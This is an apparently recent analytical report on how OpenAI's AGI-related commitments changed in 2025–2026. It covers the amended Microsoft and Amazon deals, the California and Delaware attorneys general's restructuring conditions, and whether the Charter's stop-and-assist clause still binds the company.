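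The companies did not say what that definition was. If it was still the profit test, it referred to limits on early investors' returns that the restructuring had abolished. The companies may have kept $100 billion as a fixed sum, or agreed on a different definition in October.

The arrangement lasted exactly two months more. Microsoft had discussed suing over whether the Amazon partnership broke its contract, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Chinese by 张, in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. It did not sue. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement with these terms:

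- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, though they will normally ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a revenue share through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".
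- Microsoft stops paying a revenue share to OpenAI.

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), the central trade was that Microsoft gave up exclusivity and in return stopped making payments on the OpenAI products it resells. The companies did not publish the cap on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, but GeekWire noted that The Information put it at $38 billion.

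The table shows what reaching AGI would have changed for Microsoft under each set of published terms.

| Terms | Models and products | Research IP | OpenAI's revenue share payments | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | No rights to an AGI system | No rights to an AGI system | Commercial terms did not cover AGI | Commercial terms did not cover AGI |
| October 2025, reaffirmed February 2026 | Nothing: rights run through 2032 | Rights end, if they have not already expired after 2030 | Payments end | Exclusivity ends |
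| April 2026 | Nothing: rights run through 2032 | Not stated | Nothing: payments run through 2030, up to the cap | Nothing: exclusivity is already over |

The new terms made the revenue share more predictable for both companies. Under the October terms, OpenAI could have stopped paying in 2027 if the panel had verified AGI that year, but it might have paid for much longer if the panel never did. Now it pays through 2030 unless it reaches the cap first. Exclusivity, which would otherwise have lasted until AGI, ended immediately.

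### What the April announcement leaves open

OpenAI's April announcement does not use the term AGI. Several writers independently concluded from its phrase about technology progress that the clause is gone. Field (2026) said so in her headline, *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*. Willison read the phrase the same way, as did the veteran Microsoft reporter Mary Jo Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. They are surely right about the revenue share, because the October terms had tied those payments to AGI and it is hard to see what else "technology progress" could refer to.

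It is less clear whether the research IP term is still in force. In October it was the only part of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology that would end outright at AGI, and in April OpenAI did not mention it. An amendment normally leaves in place whatever it does not change, so the term may well survive. But the companies said they wanted to simplify the partnership, so they may have dropped it. The same uncertainty applies to the expert panel and to the computing limits on Microsoft's own AGI work. If the research term survives, the panel still has one job, and Microsoft would still lose access to OpenAI's confidential methods if AGI were verified before the end of 2030. The companies have not published the full contract, which would settle the matter.

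Even if the term survives, it would not restore the original pledge, because it would keep research with the PBC rather than the nonprofit. No published contract term now reserves AGI for the nonprofit. OpenAI has also removed the old promise from its website, and the current page on its structure mentions neither the board's power to decide when AGI has been reached nor the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's licence.

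Microsoft gained the right to use AGI in October 2025, about six months before the headlines of April 2026 reported this most important change. In April, AGI stopped determining when payments and exclusivity would end.

Microsoft's licence still has an end date, so if OpenAI first built AGI in 2033, Microsoft would have no right to it under the published terms. But if OpenAI builds AGI by the end of 2026, as Altman expects, Microsoft will have about six years of rights to whatever OpenAI releases.

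### Certainty against a safeguard

OpenAI defended the April agreement by writing that "greater predictability" would strengthen the companies' ability to build and run AI platforms at scale. The sums involved make this a serious argument. Foley reports that early in 2026 Microsoft had a $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, 45% of it from OpenAI. Two companies planning data centres on that scale had good reason not to let their payments depend on a term that neither could define. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, The Decoder recalls, two months before he signed a deal that relied on it.

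The old terms also encouraged each side to argue in bad faith, because OpenAI would profit from declaring AGI too soon and Microsoft from denying it for as long as possible, whatever the system could do. The new terms use a fixed date, 2030, which neither side can dispute. Analysts at Foley's firm, Directions on Microsoft, saw other advantages. Wes Miller thought that looser ties would help with regulators worried about customers being locked in to Microsoft, and David Berry noted that Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and could now pick the best models from several companies.

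The case against the change rests on the exclusion's purpose, which was to keep the most powerful system out of the hands of a company with no duty to the mission. When Altman told the Senate in 2023 that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit, he was explaining why a company with billions of dollars from Microsoft could still be trusted with the technology. OpenAI then traded the reservation away in a commercial negotiation for Microsoft's consent to the restructuring and, later, the freedom to sell through other clouds. These are valuable to OpenAI, but they do not serve the exclusion's purpose.

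Certainty is a good reason to replace AGI with a date, but it does not answer this objection, because any date would have been equally certain. A licence ending in 2027 would have covered much less of OpenAI's future technology than one ending in 2032. The choice of 2032 reflects Microsoft's bargaining power.

But critics can easily overrate what OpenAI gave up. The exclusion was a term in a private contract, which the two companies could rewrite at any time. Enforcing it would have required OpenAI's board to confront the company's main supplier, and after 2023 it probably also depended on a $100 billion profit test. The nonprofit still appoints the PBC's directors and could in principle use that power to keep a dangerous system from Microsoft, but only by withholding it from everyone. Under the old terms, the nonprofit could have released AGI on its own conditions and excluded Microsoft.

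The change also removed a reason to determine whether AGI has arrived. Under the October terms, billions of dollars depended on the answer, so OpenAI had a motive to raise the question, and outside experts had a role in deciding it. Under the April terms, OpenAI could build AGI without either company having to say so, unless the research IP term is still in force.

### Amazon's $35 billion

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in the company. Amazon would put in $15 billion first and another $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met" (OpenAI, 2026). Two days before the announcement, The Information had reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching an AGI milestone. Reuters could not verify this report (Sharma, *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*), and the companies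 were still negotiating at the time.

Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, confirmed half of the report. Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, but had to buy them all if OpenAI listed its shares in the United States or met "specified milestones". The obligation would lapse if Amazon had not invested the money by the end of 2028.

In the contract attached to the filing, the term for the milestone trigger is "Mandatory Funding Event". Amazon would then have had five business days to pay, GeekWire reported, but the definition is blacked out in the public version, as are the events that could cancel the commitment. GeekWire also found that the $35 billion depended on the companies' separate, unpublished agreement to develop products together. Amazon's duty to invest would end if that agreement did.

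Altman seemed to deny that AGI was the hidden milestone when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. But his statement covers only deals that stop at AGI, as the Microsoft exclusion did. The reported Amazon term would have started at AGI, with a payment to OpenAI, so Altman could have agreed to it and still been telling the truth. The Financial Times later described the milestone as a major breakthrough in AI technology, which could mean AGI or something more modest.

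Amazon has since invested the full $35 billion, with $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the rest after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not gone public, and the Financial Times reported that it had not met the technical milestone either. Amazon did not explain why it had paid, but people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that it agreed to invest the full sum only after OpenAI's April agreement with Microsoft cleared the way for Amazon's cloud business to work with OpenAI. The payment therefore involved no finding about AGI. Amazon now owns about 5% of OpenAI, and none of its investment still depends on the redacted milestone.

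Even if that milestone was AGI, it had little in common with the pledges of 2018 and 2019. Reaching it would have obliged Amazon to buy shares, and only Amazon and OpenAI could have gone to court over that obligation. It would not have slowed anything down or given the nonprofit a say over the new system. It would also have reversed the incentive in the Microsoft exclusion, under which a commercial partner lost something at AGI, because OpenAI would have received up to $35 billion from Amazon within a week of reaching the milestone.

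## What the California and Delaware attorneys general required

OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite their contract whenever both agreed, and they did so twice in six months. OpenAI has less freedom to change the conditions that attorneys general Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware set before allowing the restructuring. Those conditions apply whether or not AGI has arrived, and they preserve the mission, the nonprofit's power to choose the PBC's directors, and a committee that can halt a model's release.

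### Why two state officials had a say

A charity has no owners who could sue its directors for misusing its assets, so American states give that job to their attorneys general. OpenAI answers to those of California and Delaware. Its nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. For OpenAI, these people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

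California's attorney general has authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because a state charity law extends the office's supervision to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI had registered with the state's charity registry years before the restructuring (OpenAI, 2017).

OpenAI needed an answer from both attorneys general fairly soon. Ebrahim (2026), of Tufts University, explains that the company had raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional for-profit. This gave the attorneys general bargaining power, because a lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring for a long time even if OpenAI had eventually won.

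### What changed between the first plan and the last

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, soon after news of the plan broke. Her office hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company. She aimed to put the safety mission ahead of the PBC's financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control, and get it fair treatment in money and access to technology. Bonta's office investigated the original plan and then the revised one over about a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

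Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have been an ordinary minority shareholder. OpenAI had not committed to giving the PBC the nonprofit's mission, and Not For Private Gain thought it was unclear whether even the nonprofit would keep that mission. The table follows the group's comparison of the 2019 structure, the first plan and the outcome.

| Safeguard | 2019 structure | First plan | Outcome |
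|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit control of the business | Yes, as manager | No | Can choose directors and block unsafe releases |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Yes, through the nonprofit | Almost none | Covers the nonprofit's remaining powers and the new conditions |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not required | Required |
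| Nonprofit governance of AGI | Yes | No | No |

The attorneys general won a lot compared with the first plan, but the nonprofit still lost power on most points compared with the structure OpenAI already had, and it gained no new powers. Not For Private Gain judged the result "a substantial improvement" on the first plan but still contrary to the charitable mission, and both judgments seem right.

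### The mission and the word "safely"

The memorandum signed by the California Attorney General requires the PBC's mission to be identical to the nonprofit's, and the nonprofit's mission to remain as stated in its certificate at the time of the restructuring. The PBC must also publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. Without these terms, the PBC could have chosen a vaguer public benefit, such as making useful software, and the nonprofit could have become a health and education charity whose mission no longer concerned AGI.

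Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. It quoted Ebrahim as saying the changes signalled that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of the safety of its products.

The word "safely" was already missing from OpenAI's legal mission before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written six months earlier, quotes the mission from the nonprofit's certificate without it. The edit that removed the word must therefore have been to some other description of the mission. Jennings's office still treats safety as part of the mission, and its description includes the phrase "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology".

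The directors' duties support Ebrahim's worry better than the missing word does. Under the 2019 company's agreements, the mission came before profit in every decision, but PBC directors are now required to put it first only in decisions about safety and security.

### What the PBC's directors may consider

In May 2025 Not For Private Gain warned that, under Delaware's default rule, the PBC's directors would only have to balance the mission against other interests unless the certificate gave the mission priority. The attorneys general obtained that priority only for safety and security issues. On those issues, directors may consider only the mission and must ignore any cost to stockholders.

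The safety rule is strong where it applies. If the directors held back a profitable model for three months of extra tests, a stockholder could argue under an ordinary balancing duty that they had given too little weight to the lost revenue. The safety rule makes that revenue irrelevant, and directors who released the model early to meet a sales target would be breaking their duty.

OpenAI has not published a definition of "safety and security issues". The rule covers everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role, and Not For Private Gain at first treated this as the attorneys general's definition. But the rule mentions the committee's work after the word "including", so that work is only an example. It would also be circular as a definition, because the committee's job is to oversee safety and security.

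Whether to release a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is plainly a safety issue. It is less clear whether the rule covers lobbying against a safety law, cutting the computing power for safety research or signing a military contract. Not For Private Gain regretted that the attorneys general had not explicitly included lobbying, and in September 2026 it was still asking OpenAI how it interprets the phrase and whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. In practice, the directors make the first judgment about which rule applies, and they have an obvious reason to prefer the looser one when a lot of money is at stake.

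### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and its chair may not sit on the PBC's board. The chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He can attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives the information the PBC's directors regularly get.

The committee reviews how OpenAI handles safety and security in "model development and deployment". It can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This power would be much less useful if it depended on those thresholds, because OpenAI's staff write them and run the tests. The company could then limit the committee's power by setting the thresholds high.

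The conditions are less clear about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee's responsibilities include development, and "mitigation measures" could cover a pause in training or limits on what staff may do with a new model. But the only measure named in the memorandum is halting a release. This matters for AGI because OpenAI would almost certainly run its first AGI inside the company before selling it, perhaps for months. By the time it went on sale, the system could already be doing research, writing code and handling OpenAI's security.

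OpenAI has not published the two documents that could settle the question. One is a written consent of 15 September 2024, in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority. The other is a contract between the PBC and the nonprofit, required by the memorandum, that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The attorney general must promptly receive a copy of the contract and of any material amendment, and must get advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the public has no such right. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays to model releases, so it has used at least some of its power.

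### Class N shares and the nonprofit's approval rights

The nonprofit's control of the PBC depends on its Class N shares, which let it appoint every PBC director and remove any of them. While it holds these shares, the PBC also needs its written approval to:

- amend the PBC's corporate governance guidelines;
- change the article of the certificate that contains the mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
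- issue more Class N shares;
- create other shares that can vote on directors, apart from some Class B shares;
- amend the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately hurts the Class N holder.

These rights mainly stop the PBC from bypassing the nonprofit, for example by issuing new voting shares to investors. The PBC doesn't need the nonprofit's approval for ordinary business decisions, such as setting prices, choosing products and licensing its technology, though the nonprofit could later replace the directors who approved a decision it disliked. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit could have made such decisions itself.

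The memorandum also lets the nonprofit's board decide "whether to relinquish the Class N Common Stock, if ever." The nonprofit keeps its control and all six approval rights only as long as it holds those shares.

The main protection against this is that the nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Giving up the shares would presumably count as a change of control, though the parties did not say so. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the nonprofit's expense, and the 21 days do not start until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts. But he cannot veto the proposal, so if he thought it harmful, he would have to persuade the nonprofit to drop it or go to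 court.

The shares may have had another purpose besides protecting the mission. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk. Founders often use such rights to entrench themselves. Rights that let a loyal nonprofit defend the mission could also protect OpenAI's existing leaders from unhappy shareholders.

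### Three documents compared

California's and Delaware's conditions are nearly the same. Not For Private Gain matched them paragraph by paragraph, and the main difference is that only California requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state. It matters more which conditions OpenAI also wrote into the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

| Condition | California memorandum | Delaware statement | Document that gives it effect |
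|---|---|---|---|
| Same mission for nonprofit and PBC | Yes | Yes | Certificate, Article III |
| Only the mission counts on safety and security | Yes | Yes | Certificate, Article III |
| Nonprofit's six approval rights | Yes | Yes | Certificate, Article IV |
| Committee can halt releases | Yes | Yes | Board consent and contract, both unpublished |
| PBC gives the nonprofit staff, services and access to research for free | Yes | Yes | Contract, unpublished |
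| 21 days' notice of major changes | Yes | Yes | The agreements themselves |
| Public report at least once a year | Yes | Yes | The agreements themselves |
| Headquarters stay in California | Yes | No | The memorandum itself |

The terms in the certificate are the most secure, because they bind the PBC's directors under Delaware corporate law and the nonprofit must approve any change to the mission article. The committee's power to halt releases is arguably the most important safeguard, but its details are in a private contract between two organisations with almost the same directors. If the PBC broke that contract, the nonprofit would have to enforce it, or an attorney general would have to force the nonprofit to act.

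OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) must now publish a report at least annually demonstrating its progress toward the mission, which Delaware does not normally require of PBCs. The attorneys general did not specify what a report must contain, so OpenAI could comply with a list of popular products and charitable grants. Members of a nonprofit board committee must also be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior PBC staff at least every quarter. Not For Private Gain suggests this could mean more oversight in practice than before 2025, when the attorneys general had broader authority but no regular meetings.

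### How binding the California memorandum is

The memorandum has two features of an enforceable contract: the San Francisco Superior Court resolves any disputes, and neither party can end it alone. A court would probably treat OpenAI's commitments in it as promises, even though they are called "Representations", a word lawyers usually use for statements of fact. The parties introduced them with "It is therefore agreed", and most concern what OpenAI "will" do.

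The memorandum is weaker on remedies, with no fine for a breach and no independent monitor. The PBC is not a party to it, although many of the commitments concern what the PBC will do. If the PBC failed to publish its annual report, Bonta's claim under the memorandum would be against the nonprofit, for not making its subsidiary comply. The two are also hard to separate. Renny Hwang, who signed for the nonprofit, was deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, one of the companies in the business.

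In agreeing not to object, the attorney general relied on what OpenAI had told him, including that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. He also made his agreement conditional on OpenAI having left out no material facts, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI had misled his office, he could argue that his promise no longer held. By then, though, investors would have held their new shares for months or years, and a court would be reluctant to undo the whole transaction. He could much more easily get a narrower order, such as one requiring OpenAI to carry out a particular commitment.

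Outsiders cannot check most of this because they have not seen the information OpenAI gave the attorney general or the contracts on the committee's approval right and on support for the nonprofit. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", but the public would have trouble telling whether she had grounds to do so.

### Where AGI appears in the conditions

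The mission and the Charter both refer to AGI. Elsewhere in the California memorandum, the term appears in only three places. One is a preamble about OpenAI's importance to the state's economy, which credits California with the talent and ideas needed to make AGI benefit everyone. The other two are requirements. The committee's chair must receive any additional information given to the PBC's board on the safety and security "of AI and of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", and OpenAI must keep working to reduce risks to teenagers and others from both AI and AGI.

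The parties did not define AGI and didn't need to, because every duty that covers AGI also covers less advanced AI. Nobody has to declare that AGI has been reached or tell the attorneys general about it. Reaching AGI does not transfer any power to the nonprofit or end any licence. Not For Private Gain called the loss of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI "poignant", but accepted that such a right might have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to list on the stock market.

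In one way this is better than a promise tied to AGI. The committee can stop a model that is dangerously good at hacking without first deciding whether it does most paid work better than people. OpenAI also can't avoid its duties by denying that a system is AGI.

The strongest duties cover only safety and security, but the mission is about who benefits. If OpenAI built an AGI that was safe in every technical sense, it might have to choose between selling it widely and selling exclusive access to a few very rich customers. Under the old promise, the nonprofit could have decided how to use the system. Now the PBC's directors would balance the mission against the stockholders' interests, unless they were persuaded that so much concentrated power was itself a security issue.

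### Overlapping boards and shareholder votes

The overlap between the two boards is probably a bigger weakness than anything in the wording. In September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". It does have advantages, since people who know the business well can oversee it better than outsiders who meet a few times a year, and the two boards are unlikely to deadlock.

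But the nonprofit's main power is to replace PBC directors, and with this overlap its directors would mostly be replacing themselves. They would also have to switch between serving only the mission as nonprofit directors and serving as PBC directors, who may have to weigh the mission against the share price. Not For Private Gain argued that if most of the nonprofit's directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the power to hire and fire is effectively meaningless.

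The attorneys general recognised the problem but asked for little. Within a year of the restructuring, a second director had to join Kolter in serving only on the nonprofit's board. On a board of ten, that would still leave eight directors on both boards. Those directors must take annual training in their separate duties, but the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give it. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies.

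Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony about the two delays is some evidence against his view, but it concerns only the committee and does not show that the full board would overrule the company on a decision worth billions of dollars.

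Shareholders can also remove PBC directors. Not For Private Gain says the certificate requires a two-thirds vote and bars shareholders other than the nonprofit from removing more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The group worries that investors could use this power against directors they think care too much about the mission.

Removing directors this way would be difficult for now. When the restructuring closed, the nonprofit held 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. If each share carries one vote, everyone else had 47%, well short of two-thirds. Even with Microsoft's support, they would have needed about 90% of all the shares that the nonprofit did not own. They could then have removed three directors from a board of nine in a year, and the nonprofit would have chosen the replacements. The percentage needed falls as new shares dilute the nonprofit's stake. If that stake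 were 15%, its opponents would need about 78% of the remaining shares. That would still be hard to reach, but a serious threat of removal might influence a director well before any vote.

### Whether the rights would survive a listing

In June 2026, OpenAI said it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US securities regulator, the first formal step toward selling shares to the public, but had not decided on timing (Wehner (2026), *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina (2026), *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Altman said in September that OpenAI would not rush, which Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, interpreted as a longer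 wait.

The latest report, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (1 December 2026), puts the listing in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a $1.25 trillion valuation. In September it wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

None of the nonprofit's rights in the California memorandum ends when OpenAI goes public. Special control shares don't prevent a listing either, since Meta and Alphabet both have them. But companies commonly rewrite their certificates before going public, and OpenAI's investors could ask for weaker Class N rights. The nonprofit would have to agree to any change and give California 21 days' notice. The memorandum preserves both parties' rights over other transactions, so Bonta has not approved a listing in advance. The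 Class N rights should therefore survive unless the nonprofit's board agrees to give them up, though almost all of the board's members also run the company, which wants the listing to succeed.

The committee's approval right is less certain, because nobody outside OpenAI and the attorneys general's offices knows whether the contract behind it has an end date or an exception for a listing. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that both sets of rights would continue. The terms might become public in a listing anyway, because US securities rules require a company going public to file its certificate and material contracts. The company can black out some terms, however, as Amazon did with the milestone in its OpenAI deal.

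## The promise to stop competing and assist another project

When the attorneys general made the PBC publish the Charter, they kept alive the most unusual of OpenAI's AGI pledges, the stop-and-assist clause.

OpenAI said in the Charter that it feared the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for adequate safety precautions. When two labs are a few months apart, each has a reason to skip tests it would otherwise run, and either can remove that pressure by stopping work. Stopping would also fit OpenAI's mission, which it counts as fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome".

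### What the words require

OpenAI commits "to stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would settle the specifics in "case-by-case agreements", but it suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

OpenAI did not define "value-aligned". The term most likely means that the project shares the Charter's aims, such as using AGI for everyone's benefit and not concentrating power unduly. But it could also mean that the project shares OpenAI's own views, which would let OpenAI rule out any rival it disagreed with. The word "project" is broad enough to include a government programme or an international consortium as well as a company.

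"Safety-conscious" describes an attitude, so it is an easier standard to meet than "safe". A lab that spends heavily on safety research but has accidents could still qualify. OpenAI also didn't say whether the project has to be more careful than OpenAI itself. That would be a sensible requirement, although even a slightly less careful leader might take more time over safety once its closest rival had stopped competing.

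"Before we do" can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, the pledge applies only if a rival gets close to AGI while OpenAI is still some way off. On the wide reading, it applies if a rival gets close at any time before OpenAI has built AGI, even if OpenAI is equally close. OpenAI's reason for the clause supports the wide reading, since a race is most dangerous when the competitors are equally close to winning. But if two labs in that position both had such a clause, the wide reading would require each to stop competing and help the other.

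The suggested trigger has a similar ambiguity. Suppose OpenAI and one rival each have a 30% chance of building AGI in any given year, independently of each other. The rival's chance of building it within two years is 1 − 0.7² = 51%, which is just enough. Its chance of building it in an earlier year than OpenAI, within the same two years, is only 31%:

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7² × (0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.31

So the rival meets the trigger if "success" means building AGI, but falls far short of it if "success" means building AGI first. In an even race between two labs, neither has a better-than-even chance of being first. On the second reading, then, the clause would apply only after OpenAI had clearly fallen behind, when it would have the least to give up.

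### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not name anyone to decide whether a rival passes the tests. The PBC's directors would presumably decide initially. To invoke the promise, they would have to conclude that a competitor was winning and that their own company should let it win. A company preparing to sell shares to the public has a very strong motive to conclude the opposite.

OpenAI also did not say what evidence of a rival's progress would count. A lab's most capable system is often unreleased, so OpenAI would have to judge this from the rival's public models, rumours, or whatever the rival chose to show it.

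"Assisting" could mean anything from only sharing safety research to handing over computing power, model weights and staff. OpenAI's 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the clause as being about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them", which suggests help with safety rather than with building the system. More generous help might not have been possible before April 2026, when Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology ended.

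"Stop competing" is vague as well. The Charter's concern is a race to AGI, so OpenAI would at least have to stop training more advanced models. It is less clear whether the company would have to stop selling ChatGPT. Sales could pay for the assistance, but they also give the rival a reason to keep rushing out new models.

OpenAI didn't say when its duty to stop competing and assist another project would end. The leading project might stall, change owners, or become careless once it had no close competitor. By then OpenAI could have lost the researchers it would need to start again, so the decision to stop might be hard to reverse.

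A director who wanted to keep competing could cite the Charter's "Technical leadership" section, where OpenAI says that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, and that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The promise to stop and assist is more specific, which is a good reason to treat it as the exception, but the Charter has no rule for resolving conflicts between its principles.

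The planned agreements could have filled many of these gaps. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish any information on how it would put the clause into practice. Not For Private Gain asked again in September 2026, adding that OpenAI had given little public indication of how it regards the obligation. It wanted OpenAI to confirm in the PBC's first annual report that it is still committed and describe any preparations.

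Until such agreements exist, the clause is partly a promise to negotiate, and courts rarely enforce those. The other project would also have to agree, and it might not want OpenAI's help.

### Whether the clause binds the PBC

The restructuring ended the agreements in which investors had accepted that the Charter's principles came before profit, so the promise to stop competing and assist another project now depends mainly on one sentence in each attorney general's conditions.

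In the fourth paragraph of the memorandum, the California Attorney General (2025) and the nonprofit agreed that the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". On a strict reading, the PBC only has to publish the Charter and the rest of the sentence describes the document, so OpenAI could comply by leaving a web page up. On a more generous reading, "will use" is as much a promise as "will publish".

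The generous reading seems better, because it would have been strange to negotiate for a duty to publish principles that nobody has to follow. But even on this reading, a company can "use" a principle and still conclude that it doesn't apply in a given case.

Delaware's wording looks stronger than California's. The Delaware Department of Justice announced that having the same mission as the nonprofit "will include the PBC using the principles" in the Charter, which commits the company to using the principles and doesn't mention publishing them. But this wording comes from a press release, and Not For Private Gain treats the matching paragraph of the Delaware statement as equivalent to California's, summarising both as a duty to publish. One lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", in a Financial Times article that Not For Private Gain quotes.

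Commentators' accounts of whether the stop-and-assist commitment still binds OpenAI seem to conflict. The written introduction to *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast episode from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists the commitment among the things that remain "binding". The same month, Not For Private Gain wrote that the clause would have to be in the PBC's certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally, and that it isn't there.

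They disagree less than it appears, because the podcast's guest, the litigator Tyler Whitmer, also signed the Not For Private Gain statement. He told 80,000 Hours that he would have loved to see some of the Charter in the certificate, but that even a reference in the attorneys general's conditions was more than he had expected. Both descriptions can be true, because the attorneys general can hold OpenAI to a commitment that includes the Charter, but the PBC's directors have no separate duty under corporate law to follow the clause. A stockholder would have little basis to sue over it.

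Whitmer also thought that if the Charter did not guide the company, it would at least guide the attorneys general, which he called "the next best thing". That has some practical value because an attorney general who doubts that the nonprofit is serving its mission has to say what serving it would look like, and can use the Charter, a standard OpenAI wrote for itself, to do so.

The certificate might still help indirectly, because it requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. OpenAI put the clause under the heading "Long-term safety" and gave a safety reason for it, so whether to keep competing with a careful rival looks like a safety issue. If it is one, directors could not refuse to stop on the grounds that stockholders would lose money. They could still refuse on the grounds that AGI would be safer in OpenAI's hands than in the rival's, a belief that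 could plausibly be sincere.

If directors treated the decision as an ordinary business matter, they would also have to consider stockholders' interests, and would find it very hard to justify abandoning the company's main business. So a lot depends on how OpenAI interprets "safety and security issues".

### Whether OpenAI could edit the Charter

The approval and notice rules that protect the PBC's mission do not cover the text of the Charter. The paragraph on notice mentions "the PBC Delaware charter", but that means the certificate of incorporation.

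If OpenAI deleted the stop-and-assist clause from its website and left the rest of the Charter in place, it could reasonably argue that it had not broken the memorandum. The PBC must publish the Charter "as published at" OpenAI's own web address, and the parties gave no date for the text. They were more specific about other texts, tying the nonprofit's mission to the wording in its certificate at the time of the restructuring, and the Safety and Security Committee's powers to a board consent with a specific date. They also agreed that the memorandum contains all their terms, so OpenAI could dismiss any unwritten understanding that the Charter would stay the same.

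The attorney general would reply that in October 2025 those words referred to a specific document that OpenAI had published seven years earlier. If OpenAI could replace it with anything it liked, the state would have obtained nothing. Courts try to avoid readings that make a term worthless, and California law implies a duty of good faith in every contract.

If OpenAI deleted a whole commitment, the attorney general would probably have the better argument, but he could not be confident of winning. Nobody would call a minor update a breach, such as correcting the Charter's outdated statement that OpenAI's public goods "today" include publishing most of its AI research. But the memorandum has no test for distinguishing a correction from a weakening of a commitment, and OpenAI has no duty to warn anyone before it makes either change.

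So far the question is hypothetical. The Charter on OpenAI's website contained the full clause in June 2026, and Not For Private Gain found the clause still there in September. OpenAI appears not to have changed the text, since the introduction still says that the document reflects a strategy refined "over the past two years", which was true in 2018.

### Altman's new principles

Altman left the clause out of *Our principles*, which OpenAI published on 26 April 2026. He lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and doesn't mention the Charter.

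The passage closest to the clause comes under resilience. Altman expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure they have sufficiently solved serious alignment, safety or societal problems "before proceeding further". Under the Charter, OpenAI gives way and the other project finishes the work, whereas Altman describes everyone working on the problem together before OpenAI continues its own work. He doesn't make this collaboration depend on AGI, a rival's lead or the rival's values.

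The periods of collaboration described in the new passage could restrain OpenAI while it is well ahead, which the stop-and-assist clause can never do. Being well ahead may be the more relevant case if OpenAI is about to reach AGI itself. But Altman only predicts these periods. He does not promise to take part in them or say who would decide that one had begun.

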